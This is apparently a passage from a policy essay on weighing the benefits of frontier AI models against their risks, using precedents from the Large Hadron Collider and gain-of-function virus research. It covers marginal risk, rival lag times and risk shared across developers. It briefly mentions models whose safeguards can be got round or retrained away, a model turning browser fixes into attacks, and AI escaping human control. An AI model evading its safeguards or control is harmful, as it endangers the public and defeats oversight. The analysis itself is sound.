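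The assessor should use the same method to value unforeseen benefits and unforeseen harms. If unknown benefits count as zero, so should unknown harms. An average over past technologies should include asbestos and leaded petrol, which people adopted before they understood the damage. An assessor who uses *Machines of Loving Grace* should also read *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's companion essay on the risks.

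The same method can give a larger value for unforeseen benefits than for unforeseen harms. One reason to expect this is that the benefits have been larger so far. In Clancy's model, new scientific dangers would have to kill an extra 0.15% of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population, to outweigh the historical benefits of science. The forecasts he trusts most are much lower. This comparison leaves out any chance of ending civilisation, and including it makes his case for faster science much less clear. Another reason is that people copy good uses of a model, while developers have reason to block harmful ones and the police have reason to investigate them.

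On the other hand, a harmful use often needs less cooperation from others. A new drug has to go through years of trials, while a fraudster can try a new scam immediately. People can also usually get a missed benefit later, but they can't undo some kinds of harm. Amodei himself argues that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. If so, much of the unforeseen benefit would arrive whether or not any particular model was released. The same might be true of some harms, since a criminal could use a rival's model.

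For everyday uses, the historical record is probably the better guide, and unforeseen benefits are likely to exceed unforeseen harms. The record is a much weaker guide to a skill that lets a few people do enormous damage, such as designing a virus, because few past technologies gave so many people that power. An assessor might therefore give some net credit for unforeseen uses of a model's writing or programming skills, but none for unforeseen uses of its advanced virology skills.

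It may be more honest to leave unforeseen effects out of the main estimate and ask how large they would have to be to change the result. In the earlier example, the model with a benefit of 100 failed the justification test by 20. Its developer could make it pass by adding 25 for uses that nobody has thought of, and no one could prove the figure wrong. The assessor could instead report that the model passes only if its unforeseen benefits exceed its unforeseen harms by more than 20. The developer would then have to explain why a difference that large should be expected.

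## How have public bodies weighed research with unforeseeable benefits?

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to study the forces between particles, and nobody knows whether its discoveries will ever have a practical use. Economists estimated the collider's benefits minus its costs in euros, but did not forecast accidents. American officials also found it hard to predict the benefits of experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and an accident in one of these experiments could start a pandemic. Analysts modelled such accidents in detail, which gave a partial estimate of the risk, but they described the benefits only in words. Neither assessment put benefits, costs and risks in the same units.

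### The Large Hadron Collider

Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared the benefits of the collider with what it would cost from 1993 to 2025. Their calculation comes down to

net value = (U − C) + E + Q

U is the benefit to people who use what the collider provides, such as training or software, and C is the cost of building and running it. E is the value people place on the new knowledge for its own sake. Q is the value of future practical uses that nobody can predict. The researchers convert U and C to 2013 values at 3% a year.

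| Benefit | How the researchers valued it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pay for the time other scientists spend on papers that build on LHC results | €0.3 billion |
| Training | Extra pay that about 36,800 students and young researchers earn over their careers | €5.5 billion |
| Technology | Suppliers' extra profits from other customers, and money that outsiders save by using CERN's free software | about €5.3 billion |
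| Public interest | Travel costs of visitors, and time people spend on LHC news and websites | €2.1 billion |
| Knowledge for its own sake (E) | What people say they would pay each year | €3.2 billion |
| **Total** | | **€16.4 billion** |

The cost was €13.5 billion, which leaves a net value of €2.9 billion. The researchers assumed that papers by the collider's own scientists were worth exactly what it cost to pay their authors, so they left both the papers and the salaries out of the table.

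The researchers valued the LHC's training by surveying 384 current and former students. Those who already had jobs thought their time at the LHC had raised their pay by 9.3% on average. The researchers increased this to 11.8%, because the experience also steers some people into better-paid industries, and applied it to 40-year careers. Some of that premium may come from winning jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have had, in which case society gains less than the students do.

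To estimate E, the researchers interviewed 1,027 university students in four countries and asked whether they would pay nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2 a year towards LHC research. About 73% said they would pay something. The researchers applied those students' answers to the same share of university-educated adults in CERN's member states, with an allowance for other countries, and assumed that people without a degree would pay nothing.

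Researchers who estimated the net benefit of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) set Q, the value of unforeseeable uses of its discoveries, to zero. They reasoned that any figure would be a guess, because nobody can say what use society might make of knowing that the Higgs boson exists, a particle discovered at the LHC in 2012. They assumed only that Q isn't negative, so they expect their total to be too low.

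Many of the other inputs were also uncertain, so the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each of 19 inputs a range of possible values, picked a number at random from each range, and calculated the net value. They repeated this 10,000 times. The net value averaged €2.9 billion and was negative in fewer than 9% of the runs.

That 9% is probably too low, because the simulation can only reflect uncertainties that somebody has expressed as a range. For example, more than half of the technology benefit comes from GEANT4, a free program that simulates how radiation passes through matter. Florio and colleagues valued it at €2.8 billion, nearly as much as the collider's entire net value. They assumed that each organisation that had not helped write GEANT4 would otherwise have spent about €35 million, GEANT4's full production cost, on its own program. It seems more likely that many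 would have shared a program or done without one. But the simulation let GEANT4's value vary by only 30% either way, so it never fell below about €2 billion in the 10,000 runs. If GEANT4 were worth €0.5 billion, the collider's net value would fall to about €0.6 billion.

The survey figure matters as much. The researchers added up 30 years of payments without discounting them. At their own discount rate of 3%, E would be about €2.1 billion instead of €3.2 billion. On the other hand, E could be too low, because the students couldn't offer more than €2 and surely some people without degrees care about physics. An assessor who rejected such surveys would get a net value of about −€0.3 billion. The collider would then pass only if its unforeseen uses were worth at least €0.3 billion, a modest assumption at about 2% of its cost.

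The calculation came too late to affect the decision to build the collider, which had been running since 2009. It is also of little use for assessing R, because Florio and colleagues left out major accidents as unpredictable and treated pollution as negligible, since most of the machine is about 100 metres underground.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might change in nature. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2016) traces the controversy over this research to 2012, when two teams published experiments with H5N1, a deadly bird flu. They had passed the virus through ferrets until it could spread between the animals through the air.

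In October 2014, after a series of laboratory safety lapses, the US government paused funding for work it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. An agency could exempt a project only if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security.

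The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, hired a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. An expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), advised on the design of the study. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented Gryphon's results to the committee. For accidents, his team multiplied three quantities:

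risk = chance of an infection outside the laboratory × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × deaths and illness that follow

Gryphon estimated the risks with models of equipment failure, human error and the spread of disease. Basic data on laboratory accidents were missing, so it compared each modified virus with its natural version instead of giving an absolute risk. This was enough to rank experiments by risk but not to weigh their risks against their benefits, since a virus that is three times as dangerous as another might cause three expected deaths a year or three thousand.

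The study of benefits had no numbers at all. Gryphon collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists and vaccine makers. It then judged whether each benefit depended on gain-of-function methods or whether other methods could also provide it. These are some of its findings for influenza:

| Change to the virus | Effect on accident risk | Benefit |
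|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in eggs or cell cultures | More laboratory infections, but only at growth levels that researchers hardly need | Uniquely important for making enough vaccine |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | Worse outbreaks, but only in rich countries with large stocks of the drugs | Uniquely important for developing and approving new drugs |
| Easier spread of bird flu between mammals | A large increase in the risk of a pandemic | Helps to show which wild viruses are a threat, though other data contribute more |

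The riskiest change in the table is therefore also the one whose benefits are easiest to replace. A single verdict on all gain-of-function research would have hidden this, because valuable enough vaccine work could have justified the entire field, including the ferret experiments.

Gryphon also considered deliberate harm. An employee who stole a virus and secretly infected somebody would be much more likely to start an outbreak than a sick laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health. Casagrande calculated that one such incident every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents, and recommended giving security as much attention as safety. He thought publishing more influenza methods added little risk, because most of the dangerous ones had already been published.

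Outsiders had little time to check any of this. Klotz, a biosecurity specialist, explains in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so he read one chapter closely.

The committee's report, circulated as a draft in May 2016 (NSABB, 2016), concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight, namely work likely to produce a pathogen that would both spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. The committee wanted officials to judge such proposals one at a time before funding them. It accepted that some experiments should not be done because their benefits don't justify their risks, but it gave no formula for identifying them.

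### Should a benefit count if a safer method could provide it?

Critics of the research thought that most of its supposed benefits should not count. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that scientists could learn many of the same things from safer work. They cited the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War, which requires an experiment to yield results "unprocurable by other methods". On this view, an assessment of an experiment that could cause a pandemic should count only the benefits that no safer method could deliver.

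This amounts to a choice of baseline. Suppose that a dangerous experiment has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 40. Compared with doing nothing, it has a net benefit of 60. But if a safer method would bring a benefit of 80 at a risk of 2, its net benefit is 78, and choosing the dangerous experiment instead adds 20 of benefit and 38 of risk. Leaving aside costs, the more dangerous option is better only if

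B₁ − B₂ > R₁ − R₂

where 1 is the dangerous option and 2 is the safer one. ICRP's version of the justification test would let the dangerous experiment through, since it asks only for a positive net benefit.

The critics' rule is slightly stricter than this formula because it subtracts the safer method's benefit but not its risk. If the experiment had a risk of 25 and the safer method a risk of 20, the experiment would fail the rule because its extra benefit of 20 is less than 25, even though it adds only 5 of risk. The difference hardly matters when the safer method is a computer simulation, but it could matter when both methods are hazardous.

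Defenders reply that safer methods, such as simulations or work with harmless fragments of a virus, may suggest which mutations matter, but only experiments with the whole virus can show what those mutations do together. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes two scientists who worked on a 2015 experiment with a bat coronavirus. Peter Daszak argued that such work helps to show which pathogens to study first. Ralph Baric said the experiment had shown that this virus could already overcome important barriers to infecting people.

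Gryphon's findings partly support both sides. Gain-of-function data are particularly helpful when a new virus first appears and officials know little else about it. But Casagrande warned that nobody can use easier spread among ferrets to calculate how much more a virus would spread among people. This makes the experiments less useful for forecasting and their danger harder to estimate.

The committee adopted a weaker form of the critics' rule. A risky project could go ahead only if there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that posed less risk. In the first example, the safer method provides 80% of the benefit, so it isn't equally efficacious and the condition doesn't block the dangerous experiment. It seems better to compare the dangerous experiment's extra benefit with its extra risk. A safer method is also a poor substitute if nobody is willing to fund it and carry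 it out. If the safer method would take five years longer, getting the answer sooner is part of the dangerous experiment's extra benefit.

The rule particularly disadvantages unforeseen benefits. A scientist can't show that safer methods would fail to produce an unknown benefit, so a strict version of the rule would give that benefit no value. This wouldn't matter for a project with little risk, since there would be no safer method to compare it with.

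### From case-by-case review to a ban

Funding resumed in December 2017 under a policy that required case-by-case review and included the committee's condition on alternatives. A broader policy followed in 2024. But the covid pandemic had increased fears of a laboratory leak, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work and write new rules.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all earlier policies. It states that some research has risks that clearly outweigh its benefits and "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It forbids federal funding for work that has one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and could also cause significant harm to society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government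 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

For borderline projects, the scientist and a committee at her institution must write a risk-benefit assessment, which goes to a single independent review body. That body makes sure that the project stays outside the forbidden category, and it cannot approve dangerous research on the grounds that the benefits are large. ICRP similarly refuses to weigh the benefits of radioactive toys, although influenza research has far more to offer.

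Some weighing remains, since a footnote to the definition states that some research will help to develop medicines and vaccines, and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. It is unclear how much weighing the footnote allows, and the answer could decide some important cases. For example, the list of seven outcomes includes making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, yet Gryphon considered such experiments uniquely important for developing new drugs.

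Scientists disagree about the new US policy on gain-of-function research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of the research, welcomed it (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks its wording could make it either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the new rules will take effect in mid-November.

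### How far do these precedents apply to a frontier model?

Gryphon's practice of separating the work by type is probably the most useful precedent. An assessor of a frontier model could ask how much benefit and risk each skill brings. Suppose a model has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 30, and a version without advanced virology has a benefit of 97 and a risk of 12. The full version passes when compared with no model, because its benefit exceeds its risk by 70. But advanced virology adds only 3 to the benefit and 18 to the risk, so the developer should release the reduced version and perhaps give the full one to a few approved laboratories.

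Safer means of this sort include a less capable model, a specialised tool, or the same model with some of its training data removed. A patient who wants her hospital letter explained would hardly notice the difference, but a scientist designing a vaccine might lose a great deal, and the defenders' reply would apply to her. Skills are also harder to separate in a model than in a research programme. NIH can fund the vaccine work and refuse the ferret work, whereas a model's knowledge of ordinary biology may be enough to help with dangerous biology too. Whether a rival already offers the missing skill affects both the benefits lost and the harms avoided by leaving it out.

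The American rules work because the government pays for the research. Scientists who break them can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. That threat means little to a company funded by investors and customers. The U.S. Government leaves privately funded research to possible future laws, so the policy largely doesn't cover a company that does the forbidden virus experiments with its own money. The ban also excludes purely computational design of new pathogens, unless it involves certain foreign countries or organisations, though the White House is to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

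A public sponsor can also share its internal accounts with assessors. Florio and colleagues used CERN's and interviewed more than 1,500 people. An outside assessor of a frontier model would need similar access to costs, usage records and safety tests, which a company has commercial reasons to refuse. Even when assessing public research, Gryphon had to rely on laboratory scientists for details of their own experiments, because nobody else knew them, and those scientists had an interest in the outcome.

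Scale makes a frontier model different from either precedent. A few laboratories could stop their influenza experiments for three years while officials deliberated. A frontier model would be out of date after a pause that long, and pausing it after release would take it away from millions of people. Scale also changes how an assessor can measure benefits. The collider study valued the public's interest partly by the time people spent on it. Two minutes of news for half a billion people, at €17 an hour, comes to about €280 million. This method would not suit a chatbot, because it would rate a slow one that kept people at their screens above a quick one.

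Setting the value of unforeseen uses to zero is less cautious for a frontier model than for the collider. Florio and colleagues could assume that Q was at least zero because any harmful use of the Higgs boson is remote. Some unforeseen uses of a frontier model will be crimes, so Q could be negative. In this respect the virus experiments are the closer precedent, since their worst harms fall on people who had no part in the work. Gryphon's estimates included deaths anywhere in the world, and an assessor of a frontier model would likewise have to count harms to people who have never used it.

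## How much of the benefit and risk depends on this particular model?

Without the model that explained the hospital letter, the man who received the letter would probably have asked another chatbot. The person trying to break into the water utility could also have used another model or an existing tool. An assessor deciding about one model should therefore count only its counterfactual benefit, as with the enzyme discovery, and its **marginal risk**, which is the risk it adds to what other models and existing tools already pose.

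### A benefit that lasts four months

The latest Stanford estimate puts American users' surplus from all chatbots at $183 billion a year. Suppose a new model would raise this by 10%, or $18.3 billion a year. The 10% is an assumption, since the Stanford surveys didn't measure what any single model adds. If a rival would have released an equally good model four months later, users would have had the improvement from then on anyway. The new model's own contribution is

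0.10 × $183 billion × 4/12 = $6.1 billion

If the rival would have closed the gap steadily over the four months instead of all at once at the end, the contribution falls by half to about $3 billion. Slow adoption should delay the $6.1 billion without reducing it, because users who need three months to adopt the new model would probably have needed three months to adopt the rival's too.

A model can bring harm forward in the same way. If it makes a type of fraud easier four months before a rival would have, it is responsible for four months of additional fraud and gives banks four months less to prepare.

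### How soon would another model take its place?

*GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how long leading models stayed ahead on an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks. Some lost the lead by less than the margin of error, so counting only clear changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

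Seven weeks probably underestimates how long users would wait for a rival model, because developers sometimes overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1. If OpenAI had built neither, users would have waited longer than 96 days for a model better than o1-mini.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier closed models. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. Requiring a higher score would have made the average lag six months. The gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are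 open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some open models may have scored badly on private tests because of the companies hosting them.

The lag also depends on the skill. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the American counterpart of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that it was about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025 but matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. AISI put the model's lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that the next version, GLM-5.3, is the best open model at cyber tasks and 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

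The right figure depends on which models the assessor imagines away. With the same assumed 10% improvement, the benefit brought forward would be:

| What is missing from the baseline | What people would use instead | Delay | Benefit brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model | The next model to take the lead | about 7 weeks | about $2.5 billion |
| All closed models | The best open-weight model | about 4 months | $6.1 billion |
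| All American models | The best Chinese model | about 7 months | about $10.7 billion |

The last delay is an average since 2023 from Epoch AI, which found gaps of between 4 and 14 months.

Honest and malicious users may also turn to different substitutes. The man with the letter can switch to any closed rival the same day. If the closed models refuse to help an attacker, he may have to wait for an open one, but he can then remove any safeguards that get in his way. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software attacks. So a new closed model with weak safeguards might bring ordinary benefits forward by seven weeks and cyberattacks by six months. If its safeguards hold, it might bring forward the benefits without the attacks.

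### What the survey of users can tell us

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value their access to AI. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and those who used several did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. The researchers think this may hint that the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

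The similar valuations are weak evidence for this because the survey asked about losing all AI tools at once. Suppose Claude users and Gemini users would each want $100 to give up AI for a month. They might lose only $2 if they had to switch to the other tool, or they might lose $90. The survey would record $100 in both cases.

The finding about people who use several tools is more helpful. If each tool did something valuable that the others couldn't, someone who uses three should have more to lose than someone who uses one. But people may try a second tool because the first disappointed them, which would hide the effect. A better survey would ask how much someone would have to be paid to give up one named tool while keeping the rest.

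A few users may care a great deal which model they have, even if most hardly do. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Its author still pays for the most capable model. Since a minority of users account for most of the estimated surplus, a short lead on difficult tasks could be worth more than a survey of typical users suggests.

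### The marginal risk of publishing weights

Marginal risk became a central idea in the argument over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of people made without their consent |
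|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms can remove the images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models can depict a chosen person, and non-experts can use them |
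| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since some models run on a phone |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay in use |
| **Marginal risk in 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

The researchers then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A study might show, for instance, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not whether the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that such studies don't show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies are wrong.

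In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on the benefits and risks of open models. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had required the department to produce it. This report, too, assessed what open weights add to the risks and benefits of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

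Such a verdict can go out of date quickly. The low rating for software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were published but before users received them. Exploiting a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw, but the result casts doubt on the assumption. It also means that a new model no better at exploiting published fixes would add little risk of such attacks, because attackers can already download GLM-5.3.

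*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The model's improved reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got round its safeguards, and other people could retrain it in ways that weakened those safeguards further.

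### A baseline that keeps rising

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines: human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline matters more when the baseline changes with each new leading model. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last leader, then after 17 leaders the risk could reach 1.1¹⁷, or about five times its original level, although no single release looked like a large step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular.

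European transport regulation avoids this with a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing one. A railway can meet that standard while carrying more passengers, but meeting it would be harder for a frontier model, because the skills that make it worth releasing often add risk.

Another solution is to use a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and past incidents to estimate each step of a scenario, such as a cyberattack, in a world without language models, and then estimates what the models add. This method doesn't work in the same way for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because that can't happen in a world without such systems. All of that risk comes from AI, and an assessor of one model still has to work out how much of it that model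 adds.

Assessors should also express the size of an increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Setting total benefits against marginal risk

A common error is to count all of a model's benefits but only its additional risk. Suppose a model brings its users a benefit of 100 and causes harm of 60. Without it, they would use other models, which would bring them a benefit of 97 and cause harm of 55.

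- Compared with no AI: 100 − 60 = +40
- Compared with the other models: (100 − 97) − (60 − 55) = −2
- Total benefit against marginal risk: 100 − 5 = +95

The +40 and the −2 are correct answers to different questions. The +95 is invalid because it assumes that the other models exist when counting harm but not when counting benefit. A critic of AI can make the opposite mistake by subtracting the total harm of 60 from the extra benefit of 3. An assessment has to measure benefit and harm against the same baseline world, even if honest users and attackers turn to different models in it.

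This mistake is easy to make in a short phrase. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes in a footnote that the benefits of open models at the frontier "likely outweigh their marginal risks". That would be an error if he meant all the benefits of those models, but he has just described the benefits as unique to open models, so he may have meant only the additional ones. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework has no way of weighing marginal benefits against marginal risk, and that it leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model.

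### Five developers and a 2% risk

Even correct marginal assessments of every model can miss most of the total risk. If five developers together create a 2% chance of a disaster, and removing any one of them would lower it to 1.9%, each has a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. These add up to only 0.5 points, so the five assessments leave out the other 1.5.

This could happen if the main danger is a skill that all five models have, such as helping a terrorist design a virus. The terrorist needs only one model, so removing one hardly hinders him while the other four remain. Suppose this shared danger accounts for 1.5 points, and each developer adds 0.1 points of its own, perhaps through weak security in its data centres.

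| Developers still operating | Total risk | Reduction when the latest one left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | – |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1 points |
| 0 | 0% | 1.6 points |

The sum of the models' marginal risks can also be too high. If a disaster required two developers' models together, removing either one would prevent it. Each model's marginal risk would then equal the whole risk, and adding them would give twice the real risk.

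The benefits have the same gap. Suppose the five developers together bring a benefit of 150, and removing any one lowers it only to 146 because its customers switch to the other four. The marginal benefits add up to 20, which leaves 130 not attributed to any developer. An assessor who counted the missing risk but not the missing benefit would judge the group too harshly.

In the earlier example of three developers, every model passed on its own but the group failed. The reverse can also happen. If the harm of the disaster is set at 6,000, purely for the arithmetic, the total risk is 120 and each developer's marginal risk is 6. Each developer's marginal benefit is only 4, so all five fail by 2, yet the group passes by 150 − 120 = 30. If all five withdrew for this reason, society would lose that 30. The marginal results mean only that five developers are too many, and that one should leave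 before anyone repeats the calculation.

### Who should answer for the shared risk?

One remedy is to assess the developers together, against a world with none of them. This assesses the group correctly but doesn't show what each company should do. Suppose a government limited the total risk to 1%. In the table, the risk would still be 1.6% even if four developers withdrew. The developers could meet the limit only by reducing the shared danger, for example by all removing the same virology skill. If one developer kept the skill, most of the reduction would be lost. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an open problem, partly because companies measure risk in incompatible ways.

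Another remedy is to divide the total among the developers. Economists often use the Shapley value, which imagines the developers arriving in every possible order and averages what each one adds. In the example, whoever comes first adds 1.6 points and each later one adds 0.1, so the average is

(1.6 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.4 points

The five shares now add up to 2%. If one developer had worse security and added 0.3 points of its own instead of 0.1, its share would be 0.6 points, so the method still assigns less risk to more careful developers. An assessor would have to divide the benefits in the same way.

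Shares like these suit decisions about who should pay a tax or buy compulsory insurance, but they are a poor guide to whether one company should withdraw. A developer with a share of 0.4 points would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points if it left the market, so a government that relied on the share would expect four times the actual reduction.

The third option is for a developer to promise to withhold a model if the other four do the same. Withholding alone removes 0.1 points of risk, but if all five agree, they remove all 2 points. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because once four developers have stopped, the fifth could win every customer by releasing its model, and that release would bring back 1.6 points. Somebody would therefore have to verify what each company is doing. Ball notes that companies may face problems under competition law if they share safety information directly, and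 suggests that a government or private body act as the intermediary. If the best open-weight developers didn't sign the agreement, restraint by all the closed ones might delay a dangerous skill by about half a year without preventing it.

Conditions can also become excuses, because companies that will each stop only if their rivals stop can all carry on indefinitely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' expected systems into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because its policy allows comparisons with competitors' risk to justify releasing a model. Anthropic's policy also has a marginal-risk clause. Such a clause can be reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers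 already have an equivalent, but when every company relies on one, no company is responsible for the 1.5 points.

### What if a release makes rivals faster?

A release can also speed up the developer's rivals, an effect the discussion so far has left out. It can show them that something is possible, and it can lead customers and investors to put pressure on them. Rivals can also train their own models on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the developer publishes its methods or weights, they can copy those directly.

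In the earlier example, a rival matches the model after four months. If the rival would have needed six months had the model never come out, then the release itself shortened the lag. The model brought the improvement forward by six months, so its counterfactual benefit is about $9.2 billion, rather than the $6.1 billion calculated from the observed lag. For the same reason, the delays of seven weeks, four months and seven months in the earlier table may all be too short.

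The extra speed also adds risk. If the rival publishes its weights, attackers get them two months earlier, and the people who patch software and train hospital staff have two months less to prepare. That harm won't appear in the first developer's records of misuse, but it belongs in R because it would not have happened as soon without the release. The effect could also outlast the rival's next model if the release permanently moves the whole industry two months ahead, since all later benefits and dangers would then arrive two months sooner.

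There is little evidence about how large this effect is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* credits Z.ai's results mainly to the company's own ability, noting that it has worked on the same line of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else. If that is right, American releases may have sped Z.ai up only slightly. Epoch AI's data show a steady lag of about four months, but we would see that lag whether followers copied each leader or made the same progress independently from a later start.

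Models that a developer finishes but doesn't release, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If rivals match those models as quickly as they match released ones, counting from the day the developer finished them, releases probably contribute little to rivals' speed. If rivals take much longer, the release itself helps them catch up, and an assessor should attribute to the developer part of what its followers do.

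## How can benefits be set against a small chance of catastrophe?

To include a catastrophe in R, an assessor has to multiply an enormous loss by a tiny probability that nobody knows. It is often easier to calculate the **break-even probability**, the chance of catastrophe above which the model's expected harm would exceed its benefit.

Suppose that frontier models bring the world a benefit of $1 trillion a year, after subtracting their costs and everyday harms. The catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and the assessor values each death at $10 million, which makes a loss of $100 trillion. The break-even probability is

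$1 trillion / $100 trillion = 1% a year

She may no longer need an exact estimate of the risk. The models pass if every serious estimate is below 0.1% a year and fail if every one is above 5%. The decision is hard when estimates fall on both sides of 1%.

If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the loss would be $80,000 trillion and the break-even probability 1 in 80,000 a year. A single model has a smaller benefit than all models together. In the earlier example, a model that a rival would match after four months brought American users $6.1 billion. For a loss of $100 trillion, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 16,000. The assessor should compare this with the extra risk from that one model, not the risk from all models.

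### What a statistical life is worth

The $10 million is the **value of a statistical life**, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies routinely use values of around $10 million or more.

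This method works well for valuing a crash barrier but badly for valuing protection against a catastrophe. Somebody who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At the same rate, avoiding even a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person ($85,000). Jones replies that the payment protects all the remaining years of a person's life, so people could spread it over a decade or two.

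The method also adds up deaths as if they happened separately. Ten million deaths in one disaster might cause the collapse of hospitals and governments that the survivors depend on, and extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. For losses like these, a value of $10 million per death may be too low.

Actual government spending suggests a lower value for averting catastrophe than Jones uses. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) considers asteroids, which could also kill everybody. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence and halved a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 400,000 to its population. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same horizon. Her figure is probably too low, because she treats any asteroid that could destroy an American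 city as if it would kill the whole country. Excluding asteroids that could destroy only a city raises the figure to about $1.2 million.

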